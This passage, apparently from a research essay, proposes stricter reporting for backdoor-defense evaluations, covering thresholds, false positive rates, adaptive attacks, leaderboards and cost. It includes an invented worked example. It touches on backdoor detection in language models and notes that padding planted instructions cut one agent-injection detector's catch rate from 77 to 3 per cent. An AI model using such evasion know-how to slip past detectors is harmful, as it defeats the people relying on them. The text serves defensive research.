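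Authors should fix thresholds in advance and then check them. One detector's threshold was meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks but caught only 68 per cent. Another detector's false positive rate ranged from 12 to 32 per cent on the kinds of task in its training, and from 50 to 72 per cent on other kinds. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results could have hidden both problems.

Backdoor papers often accept higher FPRs than the 1 and 0.1 per cent in the form. *TED-LaST* (2025) sets its threshold for an FPR of 5 per cent and calls that acceptable in practice. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors in a language model by measuring how often it agrees with a smaller, clean model. Its AUROC is 0.929 to 0.974 on four attacks, but at a TPR of 95 per cent its FPR is 3.3 to 9.7 per cent, or 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms per million clean prompts. The test used 300 pairs of clean and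 triggered prompts, so even no false alarms would have supported only the claim that the FPR was at most 1 per cent.

Stricter reporting is feasible. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports that its best detector finds 69.4 per cent of the malicious circuits hidden in chip designs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 55.6 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) derives its threshold from a statistical distribution at a preset confidence level and reports the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

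The two FPRs in the form are only conventions for comparing papers. A user with a different FPR limit can calculate the TPR at that limit from the released scores.

### Damage to clean models and single classes

Xu and colleagues ran eight repairs on never-poisoned twins of BadNets models. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points on average, and the eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33. If someone repairs many downloaded models and a share $p$ of them has a backdoor, the expected loss per model is

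$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{backdoored}}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on that kind of model. With $p$ at 10 per cent, the losses given earlier for SAU and NAD work out at 2.6 and 0.5 points. A benchmark that tests only backdoored models sets $p$ at 100 per cent, which reverses the order.

The two measures of class-wise damage come from *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, which uses them to supplement ASR and overall accuracy and does not merge them into another score. The fuller version of the form includes a check of the worst class on separate images, because picking the largest of 100 losses exaggerates that class's loss.

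### Adaptive tests and raw scores

According to Yan and colleagues, an attacker can defeat a detector by changing how they train a model, even without tailoring the change to that detector. Abbasi and colleagues needed still less work to cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77 to 3 per cent. They added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that an attacker plants. However, they did not check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent, which an adaptive test must do. The form has an entry for the budget because "we tried to break it" could mean an afternoon or a month of work.

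If a report includes the raw score for each test input, readers can calculate almost any other metric themselves. They can move the threshold, change the base rate, or compare two papers on the attacks they share. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends comparing attacks input by input, which readers can't do from averages.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that AI evaluations in general should release results for each test item in a standard format. Every benchmark run already produces these results, but researchers usually discard them after computing the average. Releasing them requires converting and checking files, but not running the models again. The paper describes an archive of more than 10.7 million responses as evidence that this is practical. Because published test items may end up in training data, it suggests that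 authors could hold some items back or release them after a delay.

A report on a defense has to include the settings used to produce its scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) cites a language model that scored 63.7 on a test with one software package and 48.8 on the same test with another. The paper provides a shared format for evaluation results that records which package produced each result and allows a companion file of results for individual items. Backdoor researchers could use this format with extra fields for the trigger and the poisoning rate.

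### The form filled in for an invented detector

Suppose a detector flags suspicious images as they reach a classifier with ten classes. Its developers test eight attacks, using five backdoored models for each attack and 100 triggered images for each model. They set two thresholds on 20,000 clean images, aiming for FPRs of 1 and 0.1 per cent, and then test the detector on 5,000 other clean images. These figures are all invented:

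| Attack | AUROC | TPR at the 1% threshold | TPR at the 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.999 | 99% | 96% |
| Faint picture over the image | 0.999 | 98% | 93% |
| Stripes | 0.998 | 97% | 90% |
| Added reflection | 0.997 | 96% | 86% |
| Fewer colours | 0.994 | 92% | 78% |
| Different trigger for each image | 0.992 | 90% | 74% |
| Clean-label pattern | 0.975 | 70% | 43% |
| Image warp | 0.870 | 18% | 4% |
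| Mean | 0.978 | 82.5% | 70.5% |
| Mean of the worst two | 0.923 | 44% | 23.5% |

The rest of the form might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker trains the model and publishes it; the defender has 20,000 clean images |
| Choice of attacks | The eight most cited attacks with working public code; each has an ASR above 90% with no defense |
| False alarms, 0.1% threshold | 5 of 5,000, an FPR of 0.10% (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23) |
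| False alarms, 1% threshold | 46 of 5,000, an FPR of 0.92% (0.67 to 1.23) |
| False alarms by class, 1% threshold | 21 of the 46 come from one class, where the FPR is 4.2% |
| Worst attack | Image warp: 20 of 500 caught at the 0.1% threshold, or 4% (2 to 6); between 0 and 9% on individual models |
| Alarms per million inputs, one in 10,000 triggered, 0.1% threshold | About 1,000 false alarms (330 to 2,300); 70 real ones on average over the attacks, or 4 if all use image warp |
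| Adaptive test | An attacker who knows the method and thresholds trains 30 variants of image warp; the detector catches 1% of new images with the best variant, whose ASR is 93% |
| No backdoor | 20 false alarms in 5,000 images on clean models at the 0.1% threshold, an FPR of 0.40% (0.24 to 0.62) |
| Practical limits | 12 milliseconds per image, against 4 without the detector; no crashes |
| Release | Code, and scores for all test images |

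The old headline would be "The detector has an average AUROC of 0.978 over eight backdoor attacks." A headline based on the form would be "At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector catches between 4 and 96 per cent of triggered images, depending on the attack. It catches 1 per cent against an attacker who tried 30 variants."

A user who expects only crude patch attacks might still choose this detector. The form would also show them the class with many false alarms and the higher FPR on clean models, neither of which affects the old headline number. The intervals treat images as independent, but images tested on the same model may not be, so the entry for the worst attack also gives the range over individual models.

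### Leaderboards need an order

A company choosing among forty defenses can't study forty forms, so it needs a way to sort them. One option is to rank defenses by their worst case and show how uncertain each rank is. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares every pair of entries on the same data and counts the statistically significant differences. If two of ten entries are significantly better than a detector and five are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from third to fifth. In the paper's simulations with some tied entries, these intervals contained the true rank 98 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for intervals made by resampling the data.

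To apply this to worst cases, a tester could compare the defenses using fresh runs of each one's worst attack. Defenses with no statistically clear order would share a range of ranks. Leaderboards also change while people are reading them, but an ordinary confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the leaderboard during a test.

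Neuhof and Benjamini also predict an entry's rank on a new task, but this suits defenses less well because it assumes that new tasks come at random from the same source as the old ones, whereas an attacker picks the next attack. The method also needs many tasks. With eight attacks and a 5 per cent error rate for each, it can't guarantee more than about 73 per cent coverage unless it gives every defense the full range of ranks. Guaranteeing 90 per cent coverage would take at least 39 attacks.

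A leaderboard could instead give a partial order, in which one defense ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every attack and better on at least one. Suppose the detection rates on three attacks are 90, 60 and 40 per cent for detector P, 85, 50 and 40 per cent for Q, and 95, 30 and 70 per cent for R. P ranks above Q, but R can't be ranked against either. A buyer can discard Q and choose between P and R according to which attack seems most dangerous.

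However, a long list of attacks may leave few pairs of defenses in a definite order. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a less strict rule for comparing methods on several measures and datasets at once. The rule ranks one method above another if the first has at least as high an expected value under every scale that fits what the evaluators agree on. For example, they might agree that a lower ASR is better but not on how much accuracy to give up for it. But the rule takes an expected value over datasets, so applying it to attacks would average over them again.

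### What the extra tests would cost

Most of the form needs no extra computing, because running the tests already produces results for each attack, class and threshold. Repeated training, the never-poisoned twins and the adaptive test take a lot of extra computing.

Figures from Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the computing time needed to test a repair on CIFAR-10. They tested eight repairs against seven attacks in 118 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), using 50 pairs of poisoned model and twin, or about 2.4 hours per pair. A paper with eight attacks, five seeds for each and an adaptive attacker who trains 30 variants would need 40 pairs and 30 more models. At the same rate for each pair or extra model, that is about 165 GPU-hours, or a week on one processor. This may be too high, because each of the original pairs went through eight repairs and a new paper proposes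 only one. It may be too low if the 118 hours exclude models trained for earlier experiments. Dividing the 328 hours logged for all the BackdoorBench experiments by the same 50 pairs raises the estimate to about 460 hours, or 19 days.

Large datasets require much more compute. Abad and colleagues report that several defenses did not finish within ten hours. If a repair took ten hours on ImageNet-1K, running it on 40 poisoned models and 40 twins would take 800 GPU-hours, not counting the time to train them.

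A small laboratory could save time by using one or two independently trained clean models instead of a matching clean model for each poisoned one. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, Xu and colleagues found that this changed the estimate by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For four less stable repairs, including ANP and ABL, the change was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so those need more models. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers would not have to rerun every competing defense for each paper.

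Some researchers will still be unable to afford the fuller version. They can publish the minimum and claim less.

### Authors will optimise whatever the form asks for

Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's teams adjusted their probabilities to suit cross-entropy. Authors who know that readers will look at the TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent will likewise tune their detectors for it. This is harmless if users want a low FPR. But if authors tune a defense to the eight attacks on a standard list, its worst case on that list will no longer predict its worst case elsewhere.

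It helps to keep the attacks hidden, as NIST does in its tests. Authors can also commit to a plan before they see any results. For one of their detectors, Abbasi and colleagues registered a hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. They predicted that precision would stay low on both benchmarks. The prediction held for one version of the detector and failed for the other, and they reported both outcomes.

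A simple baseline can reveal another kind of tuning, in which a detector learns the quirks of a benchmark. In the same study, a basic classifier that used only the words in the logs had an AUROC of 0.999 on its training benchmark, partly because the software that generated the logs used different templates for attacks and harmless tasks. Its AUROC on a second benchmark was 0.52. A score of 0.99 on the first benchmark would therefore have been little evidence that a more sophisticated detector could recognize attacks elsewhere.

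Experience in medicine suggests that many authors would skip items on a voluntary form. A leaderboard could avoid this by requiring the raw scores and calculating the figures itself. Authors could then no longer choose which average to report, although they could still choose what to submit.

### The worst case depends on the list

Ranking defenses by their worst case favours authors who test fewer attacks. The form reduces the incentive to do so by including every result and an explanation of how they chose the attacks. A leaderboard should rank only defenses tested against the same list of attacks.

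Another solution is to standardise the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this for altered inputs that fool a network without a backdoor. It defines three budgets, each a limit on how many times the attacker may query the network, and for each budget it chooses a set of attacks that comes as close as possible to the strongest known result. These sets matched or beat a standard collection of attacks on most of the 13 defenses tested. Testers with more computing time can use a larger budget to get a tighter estimate.

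A similar benchmark for backdoors might set budgets of one, ten and 100 trained models. A report would then give a defense's result for a specific budget, such as "worst case after ten attempts", though the result would still depend on the attacker's skill.

### When one number is enough

A developer comparing 200 versions of the same detector needs to fill in the form only for the final version, preferably using attacks that weren't used to choose it. During development, the data, attacks and models stay the same, and the developer only has to decide which version to try next. A mean is often better than a worst case for this purpose because it is less noisy. If the TPRs on eight attacks are about equal and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, their mean has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, while the lowest of the eight has one of about 3.

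One number can also be enough to choose a defense when the user's situation is fully specified. A factory that knows its fault rates and the cost of each error can buy the detector with the lowest expected cost. A user with a fixed threshold, one relevant attack and a firm limit on false alarms needs only the TPR at that limit. If one defense does at least as well as another on every attack and every measure that matters to the user, any sensible average will rank them correctly.
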